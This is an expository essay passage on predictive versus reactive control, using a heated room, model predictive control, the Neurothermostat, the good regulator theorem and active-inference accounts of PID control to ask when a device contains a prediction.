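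Living tissue extrapolates in much the same way, and can respond to a trend with only two kinds of cell and one inhibitory connection. Åström and Murray describe how cone cells in the retina excite horizontal cells, which inhibit the cones. When the light suddenly brightens, the cones respond strongly at first and then settle at a lower level, as a controller with proportional and derivative terms would.

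### Feedforward from a measured disturbance

PID control is a form of feedback, so it waits for the room temperature to move before it does anything. Feedforward control measures whatever is about to disturb the room and corrects for it in advance. For the imaginary room, a sensor outside and a simple formula are enough:

u = 0.1(S − T_out)/3

S is the set point and T_out is the outside temperature. The formula divides the heat the room will lose at its set point by the heat the heater can supply. At 5 °C outside, it gives half power. If the outside temperature falls to −5 °C, the controller raises the output to five-sixths of full power before the room has cooled.

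*Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of lecture slides on process control, gives the example of a boiler drum, whose water level can change quickly when other parts of a factory draw off steam. A feedforward controller measures the flow of steam and adjusts the supply of water to match. The slides explain that engineers normally pair feedforward with feedback because feedforward needs at least a crude model of the process and corrects only for the disturbances it measures. If the imaginary room really lost 0.12 °C per hour for each degree, the formula would still give half power at 5 °C outside, and the room would settle at 17.5 °C. The controller would not detect the error, because its formula does not use the room's temperature.

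A delay in the heating creates a different problem. If cold from outside reached the room at once and the heater took 20 minutes to respond, the controller would have to act 20 minutes before the weather changed to correct for it perfectly. The slides include a general derivation of this result, in which the ideal controller contains a negative time delay, which no physical device can have. An engineer can approximate the ideal controller or supply a weather forecast.

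Feedforward therefore acts early without being predictive in the strict sense. It computes how much heat the room needs under present conditions, not what the temperature will be. (Whether a formula like this one nevertheless contains a model of the room is disputed.)

### A forward model and its errors

With a 20-minute delay, the heat that will reach the room over the next 20 minutes depends on what the controller has already done. A controller that stores its recent commands can therefore compute where the temperature is heading. Let h be the number of hours for which the heater has been on during the last 20 minutes. In the next 20 minutes the room will lose about 0.5 °C and gain 3h, so the forecast F is

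F = T − 0.5 + 3h

This formula is a forward model because it predicts the result of some actions from the present state. The controller applies the old thresholds to F instead of T. Suppose the heater has been off for a while and the room has cooled to 20 °C. F is then 19.5 °C, so the heater comes on. The room cools for another 20 minutes, reaches 19.5 °C just as the heat arrives, and starts to warm. When the room is back at 20 °C, the heater has been on for all of the last 20 minutes, so h is one third and F is 20.5 °C. The heater goes off, and the room peaks at 20.5 °C.

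The device with early switching points did equally well, and so would a controller that extrapolated the trend, because conditions in the example were steady. At −5 °C outside, a room near 20 °C cools at 2.5 °C per hour and warms at only 0.5 °C per hour. The device that always switches at 20 °C would let the room fall to about 19.2 °C. A forecaster with an outside sensor would calculate the new rate of heat loss and switch at about 20.3 °C, keeping the room between 19.5 and 20.5 °C as before.

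Extrapolating the trend gives the wrong answer whenever something already under way is about to change it. Ten minutes after the heater comes on in the original example, the room is at 19.75 °C and still cooling, so a straight-line extrapolation predicts 19.25 °C 20 minutes later. The forward model correctly predicts 19.75 °C because it includes the heat on its way. The error is harmless here, since the heater should stay on either way.

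Engineers have used forward models for delayed processes since the 1950s. *Predictive Control*, a later chapter of the same textbook as *Introduction*, describes a controller that Smith proposed in 1957, now called the Smith predictor. It sends each command to both the real process and a model of it, and the model produces two outputs. One is what the measurement would be now if there were no delay. The other includes the delay, so it should match the real measurement, and any difference between them is a prediction error. The controller adds this error to the undelayed output and acts on the total. If the model is perfect and nothing disturbs the process, the error is zero, and an engineer can design the rest of the controller as if the delay did not exist.

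Adding the error back in this way corrects for steady disturbances. If someone left a vent open and the imaginary room lost an extra 0.3 °C per hour, every 20-minute forecast would be 0.1 °C too high. Subtracting 0.1 °C from the next forecast would correct it without changing the forward model.

A wrong delay is harder to correct. Suppose the delay doubles to 40 minutes, perhaps because someone has turned down the pump, while the forecaster still uses 20. The heater comes on at 20 °C as before, but the room now cools for another 40 minutes and reaches 19 °C. When the room is warming, the heater goes off at 20 °C, but the temperature keeps rising to 21 °C. The forecaster now does no better than the plain thermostat did with a 20-minute delay, although the plain thermostat would do even worse with a 40-minute delay.

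| Controller | Room's range with a 20-minute delay | Room's range with a 40-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain thermostat | 19 to 21 °C | 18.5 to 21.5 °C |
| Forecaster using a 20-minute delay | 19.5 to 20.5 °C | 19 to 21 °C |
| Forecaster that has learned the delay | 19.5 to 20.5 °C | 19.5 to 20.5 °C |

Forty minutes after the heater comes on, the room is a degree colder than forecast 20 minutes earlier, and forty minutes after the heater goes off, it is a degree warmer than forecast. These errors shrink to zero by the time the controller has to decide whether to switch. Adding the latest error to the forecast would therefore not change those decisions, and the room would still range from 19 to 21 °C.

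To do better, the forecaster must use its errors to change the model. It could record its commands and the temperatures that followed, recompute its past forecasts with different delays, and adopt the delay with the smallest sum of squared errors. With a delay of 40 minutes, the errors disappear. The controller then forecasts 40 minutes ahead and brings the room back to between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. It switches the heater on when the room is at its warmest and off when the room is at its coldest, so its commands look reversed if judged only by the present temperature.

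A controller that relies on a model can perform badly when the model is wrong. *Predictive Control* gives an example in which the delay is twice as long as the process's time constant, the time it takes to complete about 63% of its response to a change. The Smith predictor becomes unstable if the actual delay is 30% longer than the delay in the model. With a delay of eight time constants, an error of about 7% is enough to make it unstable. The imaginary room is much less sensitive to such errors because its time constant is ten hours, and a wrong delay only widens its temperature range.

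### Model predictive control

The forecaster computes one future and then applies a fixed rule to it. Model predictive control (MPC) computes many possible futures and chooses among them. At each step, the controller uses a model to predict what would happen under different sequences of commands over a fixed period, called the horizon. It picks the sequence with the lowest cost, carries out only the first command, and at the next step repeats the whole calculation with new measurements. A typical cost function, in *Predictive Control*, is

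J = Σ [e(t + kh)² + ρ·Δu(t + (k − 1)h)²]

Here h is the length of one step, not the h in the forecaster's formula, and k numbers the steps of the plan. The term e is the predicted deviation from the desired temperature at each step, and Δu is the change in the command from one step to the next. The weight ρ sets how strongly the controller avoids changing the command.

Suppose the imaginary room is at 20 °C, with the original 20-minute delay, and the heater has been off for the last 20 minutes. The controller plans an hour in three 20-minute steps, which gives eight possible plans. Under every plan the room first cools to 19.5 °C, because no new heat can arrive sooner. After that, each step with the heater on raises the temperature by about half a degree, and each step with it off lowers it by the same amount. Leaving the heater off throughout would bring the room to 19, 18.5 and then 18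 °C, and the squared deviations would total 7.25. Leaving it on throughout would give 20, 20.5 and 21 °C, for a total of 1.25. Two plans, on-on-off and on-off-on, tie for the best score at 0.25. If ρ is above zero, the first is better because it involves less switching. Both begin by turning the heater on, which is the only command the controller will carry out before it plans again.

The method can respect limits, such as the heater's maximum power, and act on events that have not begun to affect the room. Given a forecast of a cold night, it can start heating in the afternoon. Designers can also use a model to work out the control rule before the controller runs. *Predictive Control* derives a case in which the process is simple, the desired temperature approaches the set point along a fixed curve, and changes in output carry no penalty. The optimisation can then be solved with a little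 algebra, and the solution is an ordinary PI controller, which computes no forecasts when it runs.

Researchers now run MPC in occupied homes. In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026), a computer at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, controlled a house's heat pump remotely and set a new heating target every 15 minutes. Unlike the imaginary forecaster, it also learned from its past prediction errors. For each step of the horizon, it collected the sizes of these errors and kept a safety margin large enough to cover 98% of them. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reviews 12 trials of advanced heating and cooling control in homes, which reported savings of 2% to 49% in energy or its cost. The trials measured savings in such different ways that the range is of little use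 for predicting what a particular house would save.

### The Neurothermostat

*The Neurothermostat* (Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, 1996) describes an early predictive heating controller designed for the Neural Network House, a real residence with more than 75 sensors and actuators. Every ten minutes, the controller evaluated all 4,096 (2¹²) possible plans for switching the furnace on and off over the next two hours, then carried out only the first step of the cheapest one.

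Three components supplied what the planner needed:

- A thermal model predicted the indoor temperature from the outdoor temperature and the furnace's operation. It was the same kind of equation as the imaginary room's, with different numbers. The constants in the paper work out at a loss of about 0.17 °C per hour for each degree of difference, and a furnace that adds about 8 °C per hour.
- An occupancy predictor estimated the probability that the resident would be at home. A look-up table gave the usual pattern for the time of day, and a small neural network adjusted it, using the day of the week and when the resident had been at home over recent hours, days and weeks.
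- A comfort model assigned a cost to the wrong temperature. It was zero when the house was empty or within one degree of 22.5 °C, and otherwise rose with the square of the deviation.

Mozer and colleagues called the comfort cost "misery". It was an estimate of the resident's discomfort, expressed in dollars so that the planner could add it to the price of gas. They asked how many hours of productive work a person would lose in a day spent in a house 5 °C too cold, and multiplied the answer by an hourly wage of $28.

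The tests were simulations. The outdoor temperature stayed at 0 °C, and the simulated house followed exactly the equation the controller used, so the controller could be wrong only about the resident's movements. Some tests used an artificial resident whose schedule the researchers could make more or less regular. Others used eight months of records from the real house, which had one occupant. For these, the researchers trained the predictor on five consecutive months and ran the test on the following month, repeating this for three such splits.

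Mozer and colleagues compared the controller with three simpler policies. One kept the house at 22.5 °C all the time. An occupancy-triggered policy lowered the target to 18 °C whenever the house was empty. A setback thermostat lowered the target half an hour before the resident's average departure time for that weekday and raised it half an hour before the average return. With the real occupancy data, the average combined daily costs of energy and discomfort were as follows:

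| Policy | Discomfort weighted lightly (1 hour of lost work) | Discomfort weighted heavily (3 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Setback thermostat | $8.12 | $9.74 |
| Occupancy-triggered | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Constant temperature | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| Neurothermostat | $6.77 | $7.05 |

The Neurothermostat cost about 10% less than its best rival at either weighting. It also beat its rivals with the artificial resident at every level of irregularity. Even when the schedule was most irregular, its occupancy predictions had about a quarter less error than assuming that nothing would change. The totals include discomfort, so a lower total does not necessarily mean that it used less gas. Mozer and colleagues pointed out that if saving energy were the only goal, the furnace could be turned off. The results show the value of predicting when the resident will be home if the thermal model of the house is perfect,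 but in a real house that model would make errors too.

The setback thermostat, which also predicted the resident's return, performed worst. It relied on averages, so it heated the house at the wrong time on days when the resident came home early or late. The Neurothermostat revised its estimate every ten minutes.

### Stored predictions and computed ones

The setback thermostat and the Neurothermostat illustrate a distinction in learning research between model-free and model-based control. A model-free controller stores the results of past experience and looks them up, while a model-based controller stores a description of how the world works and uses it to compute predictions as needed.

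In a common model-free method, called Q-learning, the controller keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. The number estimates how well things will go in the long run if the controller takes that action there. After each step, the controller adjusts it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The reward r might be the negative of the squared deviation from 20 °C. The new situation is s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ, which is less than 1, gives later rewards less weight, and α sets how fast the controller learns. The expression in square brackets is a prediction error, the difference between the stored estimate and a slightly better informed one.

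After enough practice in the imaginary room, a controller like this could learn to turn the heater on as the temperature falls through 20 °C. It would do this by comparing two stored numbers, one for "on" and one for "off". Those numbers depend on what has usually happened after each choice, so they are predictions of a sort, but no entry in the table gives the temperature 20 minutes from now.

The two kinds of controller respond differently when the goal changes. Suppose the owner lowers the set point from 20 °C to 17 °C. The model-based controller puts the new value into its cost function, and its next plan suits the new goal. The model-free controller still has a table of values learned for 20 °C, and it has to learn new ones by trying actions and observing the results. Psychologists use a similar test on rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing,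 for instance by pairing it with illness. If the rat promptly presses less, before it could have learned that pressing now brings something unpleasant, it is probably using a model of what the lever does. Rats that have had very long training often keep pressing.

Many practical controllers mix the two. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) lists a trial in Dübendorf, Switzerland, that used a model-free learning method to operate the valves of a heated floor. The controller was trained in a neural network simulation of the building and reportedly saved 27% of the energy. Once trained, it could choose valve positions without simulating anything. The use of a model to build a controller therefore doesn't show that the controller computes predictions as it runs.

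### Acting before the body needs it

Physiologists draw a related distinction for living things. In homeostasis, the body corrects deviations after they occur, much as a thermostat does. When blood sugar rises, the pancreas releases insulin, which lowers it. Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term "allostasis" in 1988 for regulation that changes the body's state to meet expected demands. The taste of food triggers some insulin before any sugar has reached the blood, and the heart speeds up at the start of exercise before the muscles run short of oxygen. Allostasis can also move the target. Blood pressure rises during effort and falls during sleep, and the body does not correct either change. Some physiologists think the new term is unnecessary because they never thought homeostasis excluded anticipation.

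Allostasis requires the body to act before a need arises, but different mechanisms can produce that early action. It can come from a fixed reflex, much as a heater can use a feedforward formula, or from a stored association, as when a person who always eats at noon gets hungry just before. The body might also compute its coming needs from a model, which is closer to what active inference proposes. Evidence that an animal prepares for a meal does not by itself show that it represents the meal or what will follow.

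In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett, who had earlier placed the thermostat at the bottom of a long series of believers, sorted creatures by how they arrive at their actions. Darwinian creatures have behaviour that is fixed at birth and improves only through natural selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions and repeat those that bring rewards. They improve within a lifetime, but they can discover a mistake only by making it, and some mistakes are fatal. Popperian creatures first test actions in an inner model of their surroundings, which eliminates many bad ones before the creature risks them. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who had observed that this lets our hypotheses die in our place. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use thinking tools made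 by others, above all words.

A bimetal thermostat resembles a Darwinian creature, with its designer in the role of natural selection, and a Q-learning controller resembles a Skinnerian one. A Popperian creature's inner model must contain enough information about the world to let the creature reject bad actions more often than chance would, but the model need not be detailed. The Neurothermostat meets this requirement for one furnace and one house, and every ten minutes it discards 4,095 plans without trying them.

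## When a controller contains a prediction

The Neurothermostat computes the temperature of the house up to two hours ahead, which few people would object to calling prediction. But several mathematical results seem to show that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it, or that simple reactive devices also make predictions. If so, prediction may be a way of describing a device rather than a fact about it, and the difference between reactive and predictive control would be a poor guide to whether a device has experience.

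### The good regulator theorem

The most influential of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that a good regulator needs a model of whatever it regulates. They also concluded that a brain, so far as it succeeds efficiently in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its surroundings. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* counts more than 1,700 citations of Conant and Ashby's paper and notes that people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

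The proof concerns a system that can be in various states s, a regulator that responds with an action r, and an outcome z that depends on both. The regulator's behaviour is a set of probabilities p(r | s), one for each action in each state. Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measured by its entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

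Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more numerous and more evenly spread. Suppose an unheated room would be at 14 °C on cold days and 17 °C on mild ones, and a heater adds 3 °C on its low setting and 6 °C on high. A regulator that chooses high on cold days and low on mild days keeps the room at 20 °C, so the entropy is zero. (It would also be zero if the regulator chose low on cold days and off on mild ones, which would keep the room at 17 °C. The measure rewards constancy, not comfort.)

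Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes took one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the more common outcome would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower their entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All of an optimal regulator's actions in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It could still choose at random between two identical heaters, but Conant and Ashby regarded such variation as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator has one action for each state, r = h(s), and this mapping from states to actions is what they meant by a model.

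The title claims much more than the theorem proves. The theorem covers only regulators that are optimal and as simple as possible, and Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other optimal regulators need not be models. It doesn't apply to a bimetal thermostat, which is not optimal because a better controller could hold the room steadier. The theorem also requires very little of a "model". If one heater setting were best in all weathers, a heater fixed at that setting would satisfy r = h(s) and so count as a model. The proof doesn't require the regulator to compute what will happen next.

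Conant and Ashby distinguished between acting on an error (feedback) and acting on its cause (feedforward). A centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat if the blood cools. But in a stream of ice-cold air, nerves in the skin detect the cold, and the blood gets warmer without cooling first. Conant and Ashby considered correction after the error primitive because it can never remove all the variation. The cow does better because it has sensors in its skin, and this kind of feedforward need not involve a forecast.

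### When a regulator must store a model

John Wentworth, who writes on the mathematical theory of agents, describes more exactly what the 1970 proof achieves. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he explains that a simplest optimal regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on it. Equivalent regulators give the same outputs for the same inputs, but they may work quite differently inside. He also points out that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state. With that access it has nothing to work out, and a regulator that merely copied the state as its output would count as a model. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops a further assumption, that the state and the action together fix the outcome.)

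In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator first makes an observation, X, and stores a summary of it, M. Later it receives a second input, Y, which determines what problem it faces, and it must choose an action using only M and Y. A building controller might read its sensors at noon and find out in the evening whether it has to heat the hall or protect the greenhouse from frost. The theorem requires the regulator to make optimal decisions and to store no more information than those decisions need. The later problems must also vary enough that, whenever two observations support different probabilities for the state of the building, at least one possible problem calls for different actions.

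If two noon observations support the same probabilities, the same actions are best in every problem, so storing any difference between the observations would waste memory. If they support different probabilities, the best actions differ in some problem, so M must differ too. M therefore distinguishes between observations exactly when they support different probabilities, which means it encodes P(S | X), the probability of each state given the first observation.

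This is a model in a much more substantial sense, because the information has to be in the device's memory however anyone describes it. But a thermostat's control problem stays the same, so Wentworth's theorem doesn't apply to it either. The theorem also doesn't guarantee prediction in the strict sense, because S may be the present state of the system. And the proof restricts what M contains but not how the regulator produces it, so a regulator could obtain M by looking up its observation in a table.

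### Control without a model

Some writers on control theory reject the idea that control requires a model. The designer of a thermostat must know that heating warms the room, and must choose a heater that is powerful enough. The thermostat contains none of this knowledge, only a switching rule. It has no information about whether the sun is about to come out, and if hot weather kept the room above the set point, it would keep following the same rule without detecting that the rule no longer worked. On this view, a device contains a model only if it has signals that affect one another in the same way as the corresponding quantities in the process it controls, as a Smith predictor does.

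One reply is that the thermostat's state already corresponds to the state of the room. The strip's curve varies with the temperature, so someone who knows the curve can describe the room more briefly than someone who doesn't. The strip and the room share mutual information, so knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. If mutual information is enough for a model, the thermostat has a model of the room.

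The curve of a thermostat's metal strip corresponds to the room's temperature, but that is probably not enough for the thermostat to contain a prediction, because a wall thermometer has the same correspondence and controls nothing. The thermostat is a controller because it has a rule for switching the heater, and that rule doesn't correspond to anything in the room. Requiring information about the future would not help much. Rooms change temperature slowly, so the strip's present curve and the thermometer's reading both carry information about the temperature 20 minutes from now. A person could use either to make a forecast, but neither device makes one itself.

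### PID control as inference

A more technical argument that reactive controllers do make predictions starts from active inference, a theory in which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between a system's model and its sensory input. *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) derives an ordinary PID controller from this theory.

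They began with an agent that has a simple model of its surroundings. In the model, each sensor reading is a hidden state plus some noise, and the hidden state returns to a target value at a rate set by a number α. The agent adjusts both its estimate of the hidden state and its actions to reduce its prediction errors, and it gives more weight to signals that it treats as more precise. With some simplifying assumptions and a constant target, the action a changes at the rate

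da/dt = π₀e + π₁·de/dt + π₂·d²e/dt²

where e is the target minus the reading and the πs are the weights. This is PID control in a form that specifies how fast the output changes, not the output itself. The weight π₀ acts as the integral gain, π₁ as the proportional gain and π₂ as the derivative gain.

The assumptions are strong. The model is linear and includes no uncertainty about the target. The agent gives errors in its sensory predictions much less weight than departures from the hidden state's predicted behaviour. In the simulations α was 100,000, so the modelled world returns to the target almost at once. Another assumption is that an action changes the reading, its rate of change and its acceleration by equal amounts. Baltieri and Buckley acknowledge that this may be false of the controlled system, but they think a model can be useful for control without being accurate.

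The huge value of α turns the agent into a PID controller and makes its estimate settle at the target, whatever the sensor reads. If a room is at 15 °C and the set point is 20 °C, the controller "predicts" 20 °C and its prediction error is five degrees, the same quantity engineers call the error. The prediction is therefore just the set point, and no part of the calculation estimates where the temperature is heading.

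Baltieri and Buckley tested the scheme on a simulated car that had to keep to 10 km/h while an outside force, such as wind, acted on it. Their program stored its estimate of the car's speed as a separate number and kept updating it. The derivation connects this program to an ordinary cruise control, which stores no such estimate but, under the derivation's assumptions, would drive the car in nearly the same way. Even the program's estimate stays close to the target speed.

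### The Watt governor

*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) applies the same method to James Watt's centrifugal governor, a device with no electronics that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two metal balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms begins to close the steam valve, which slows the engine.

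In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of control without representation. A computer doing the same job would measure the engine's speed and calculate a correction in separate steps, but in the governor, the engine's speed and the angle of the arms continuously affect each other. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people are reluctant to call the angle a representation mostly because all the parts act on one another by force. A bimetal strip also acts on its contact by force.

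Near its steady speed, the engine obeys

dω/dt = −sin(ψ₀)·(k/I)·(ψ − ψ₀)

Here ω is the engine's speed and ψ the angle of the arms, which is ψ₀ when the engine runs steadily. I is the flywheel's resistance to changes in speed, and k measures how strongly the arms affect the engine through the valve. Baltieri and colleagues derived an equivalent equation by treating the governor as an agent that observes the angle of its arms, expects it to be ψ₀ and acts to reduce the difference.

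They again needed a very large α, so that the expected angle is always ψ₀. They also set the precision of the governor's "observations" to k/I and the effect of its actions on the angle to sin(ψ₀). The two equations then agree, but only near the steady speed. Because they chose the constants to produce this match, it is no evidence that the governor estimates anything.

Baltieri and colleagues intended the exercise partly as a warning. They argue that looking for the predictive model inside the governor is a category mistake, because the model's noise terms and value of α express the uncertainty and choices of the person describing the device. One could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as the environment it observes. They add that if virtually any system can be described in terms of prediction error, such a description may explain little about systems that think.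 They still consider this kind of description a useful mathematical language for comparing theories of control.

### A model for every regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved more generally that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having a model of its environment. They treat the device and its environment as two machines that exchange actions and sensor readings in steps. The observer chooses a "good set" of combined device and environment states that count as success. The device is a good regulator if the good set contains a "regulating set", which is a set of combined states that the device and environment never leave once they are in it.

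For example, suppose a thermostat turns a heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, and the room warms by half a degree per step with the heater on and cools by half a degree with it off. The thermostat and room then cycle through four combined states: on at 19.5 °C, on at 20 °C, off at 20.5 °C and off at 20 °C. If the observer counts 19.5 to 20.5 °C as good, these four states make up a regulating set. They also give the thermostat's "beliefs", which are that the room is at 19.5 or 20 °C when the thermostat is on, and at 20 or 20.5 °C when it is off.

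Virgo and colleagues require such beliefs to change as a reasoner's would if the reasoner knew how the environment worked. If the heater is on and the sensor then reads 20.5 °C, a reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 20.5 °C. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief is the vaguer "20 or 20.5 °C". The definition allows this because the reasoner may forget information, though not invent it. Their theorem shows that a device is a good regulator exactly when an observer can give it beliefs that change consistently and according to which its goal is always met.

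The proof assumes that time moves in steps and that nothing happens at random, and it describes what the device believes is possible without assigning probabilities. It also depends on the observer's choices about where the device ends, what counts as good and which regulating set to use. An observer who counted any temperature from 19 to 21 °C as good and used the largest regulating set would say that the same thermostat, when on, believes only that the room is between 19 and 20.5 °C.

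On this account, even a doorstop has a model. It has only one state, so it has a single, unchanging belief, that everything is in one of the positions where the door stays put. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs about a case change with every clue. A thermostat is much closer to the doorstop than to the detective. It has two possible beliefs, and the knowledge of heating and cooling that connects them is in the observer's description of the room, not in the device.

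### If prediction depends on the describer

If experience depends on prediction, and whether a device predicts depends on who is describing it, then whether the device feels anything also depends on who is describing it. This is very hard to accept, because a toothache does not stop when a neurologist describes the patient's brain without mentioning predictions. The describer presumably has experiences too, and these would require another describer. Anyone who thinks that experience depends on prediction therefore needs a stricter notion of prediction, on which whether a device predicts does not depend on how people describe it.

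It may be an objective fact that a predictive description fits a device, and Virgo and colleagues hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. But a doorstop has such features too, so a theory of experience that relied on them would attribute experience to far too many things. Requiring the predictive description to be the most useful one would exclude the doorstop, but usefulness depends on the describer's purposes. McCarthy could accept that dependence because he was asking when it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs, but it is much less acceptable in an account of pain.

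*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) takes a more promising approach by distinguishing between being a model and having one. A Watt governor is at most a model of its engine from an observer's point of view, whereas a brain that generates predictions of its sensory input and uses the errors to draw conclusions has a model. The commentary suggests that having a model may matter for imagination, for thinking about what is not the case, and "perhaps even" for the difference between conscious and unconscious perception. It also proposes that we may conclude a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions.

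### Four tests for a contained prediction

That rule suggests experimenting on the device instead of looking for a description that fits it. It seems worth testing whether the supposed prediction is a separate part that someone can alter on its own, whether it can run without current input, whether it changes in response to its errors, and whether it lets the device compare alternative actions.

We can compare four devices for heating the imaginary room from earlier, with its 20-minute delay: the on-off thermostat, a PID controller with its derivative term switched on, the model predictive controller that compares eight plans for the next hour, and a lookup table. An engineer makes the table by running the model predictive controller in advance and storing the first command of the winning plan for each combination of temperature, from 10 to 30 °C in tenths of a degree, and previous heater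 state, on or off. As long as conditions outside stay the same and both devices round their readings to a tenth of a degree, the table's 402 entries reproduce the model predictive controller's behaviour exactly.

| Device | Has a separate part for prediction | Runs without current input | Changes with its errors | Compares actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| PID controller | Partly | No | Only if its gains adapt | No |
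| Lookup table | No | No | No | No |
| Model predictive control | Yes | Yes | Only if its model adapts | Yes |

In some controllers, the prediction is a separate part that an engineer can change without changing the goal. The planner's model contains a number for how fast the heater warms the room. If an engineer doubles that number without touching the heater, the controller will predict too much warming and plan accordingly, but its set point will stay the same. Someone who believes that the device has a model can therefore say in advance what kind of mistake it will make. The lookup table has no entry for the heater's strength, so fitting a stronger heater might require changes throughout the table. The on-off thermostat has only its switching temperatures. A PID controller's derivative term makes a small forecast by extending a straight line, and the engineer can separately change how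 far ahead the line extends. But the "prediction" that Baltieri and Buckley's derivation finds in such a controller is its set point, which nobody can change without changing the controller's goal.

This test may be too strict for systems that nobody designed in parts. A trained neural network might spread a forecast over thousands of connections that also serve other functions. If an engineer can alter a forecast separately, that is good evidence that the device contains one, but failure might mean only that the engineer didn't know where to look.

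The planner can run without new input because it computes temperatures for the next hour under each plan before any sensor has measured them. If its sensor failed, it could continue from the last reading, though its estimates would gradually drift from the true temperatures. The thermostat and the PID controller need a reading to act on, and the table needs one to find the right entry. A different table could also run without new input if it listed the temperature 20 minutes later for each combination of present temperature and heater commands. A device could then use each result as the starting temperature for the next lookup and so simulate a whole evening.

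Running without input is too easy a requirement to meet, because a clock could display a stored list of typical temperatures all night. The estimates should also change when the starting temperature or the proposed commands change. With that condition, the test captures much of what a Watt governor seems to lack, since the governor can respond only to its engine's actual speed.

A basic model predictive controller uses new measurements at every step but never revises its model. It therefore fails the test of changing with its prediction errors, unless a further procedure updates the model, such as the one that learned the room's delay. It still makes predictions, just as fixed equations can produce a weather forecast. A Q-learning table passes the test because its values change with its prediction errors, although it contains no predictions of future temperatures.

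PID controllers can also pass the test of changing with their errors. Baltieri and Buckley let the gains of their simulated cruise control adjust themselves in 20 cars with different starting values. The gains rose when errors had been small, so they amounted to a running estimate of how large errors usually were. The cars responded faster to outside forces but became more sensitive to sensor noise. The controller had learned from its errors, but it had not learned to forecast the car's speed. Changing with errors therefore shows that a device learns, but not necessarily that it learns to predict.

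Only the planner compares actions, since the other three devices each produce a single command. A device can predict without comparing actions, as a Smith predictor does when it forecasts the result of its commands without considering others. Comparison alone doesn't show that a device contains predictions, because a Q-learning controller compares only its stored values. The device must compare predicted results.

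Having a separate part and being able to run without input therefore come closest to what "contains a prediction" should mean. Learning and comparing actions are further abilities, which someone might independently think experience requires. The results of these tests depend much less on who describes the device than the earlier interpretations did. For example, an engineer can change the stored heating rate and check whether the plans change. What a forecast is about depends on how the device is connected, as in Dennett's example of the water tank, but those connections are also physical facts.

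On these stricter notions, the planner contains predictions and the lookup table doesn't, although they always send the same commands. Someone who thinks experience depends on containing predictions would therefore have to examine how the two work internally to tell which one might feel anything.

Very simple machines can also meet the stricter notions. A planner that learns the delay of its own heating system passes all four tests, and its program could be short enough to run on a cheap chip. If passing these tests were enough for experience, some heating controllers would already have it. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has to say which predictions matter for experience, or what else a system needs.

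## Prediction of the consequences of one's own actions

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018) that a system is conscious if it infers the consequences of its possible actions and chooses between them on that basis. The proposal grew out of active inference, the theory that Baltieri and Buckley used to derive a PID controller. Much of active inference applies to reflexes as well as planning, and only one part of it concerns the future.

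### Free energy as a bound on surprise

Active inference describes a system as having a generative model, a set of probabilities for how states of the world produce sensor readings. If s is a hidden state of the world and o is a reading, the model consists of p(s), the probability of each state before a reading arrives, and p(o | s), the probability of each reading in each state. The system also has a current estimate of the state, q(s). Researchers in the field call this estimate a belief, but it is only a probability distribution and need not involve thought.

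Suppose a room is at either 18 or 20 °C, and a heating controller with a target of 20 °C assigns the two temperatures equal probability. Its sensor reports only "right" (20 °C) or "wrong" (18 °C), and is correct 80% of the time. The surprise of a report o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability the controller assigned to that report. Less probable reports therefore have higher surprise, but the term does not refer to a feeling. Here "wrong" had a probability of one half, so its surprise is 0.69.

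In a realistic model, calculating surprise would mean adding up the probability of a reading under every possible state of the world, and there are usually far too many. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, explain how the theory gets round this with a quantity called variational free energy:

F = D_KL[q(s) || p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

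The last term is the surprise. The first is a KL divergence, which measures how far the system's estimate is from the correct one given the reading. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and the two are equal when the estimate is correct. An equivalent formula leaves out the correct estimate, which the system doesn't have:

F = D_KL[q(s) || p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

The first term now measures how far the estimate has moved from its starting point, and the second measures how well the estimate accounts for the reading. If the sensor reads "wrong" and the controller keeps its even odds, its free energy is 0.92. Free energy reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the controller gives 18 °C a probability of 80%, which is the same probability that Bayes's rule gives directly.

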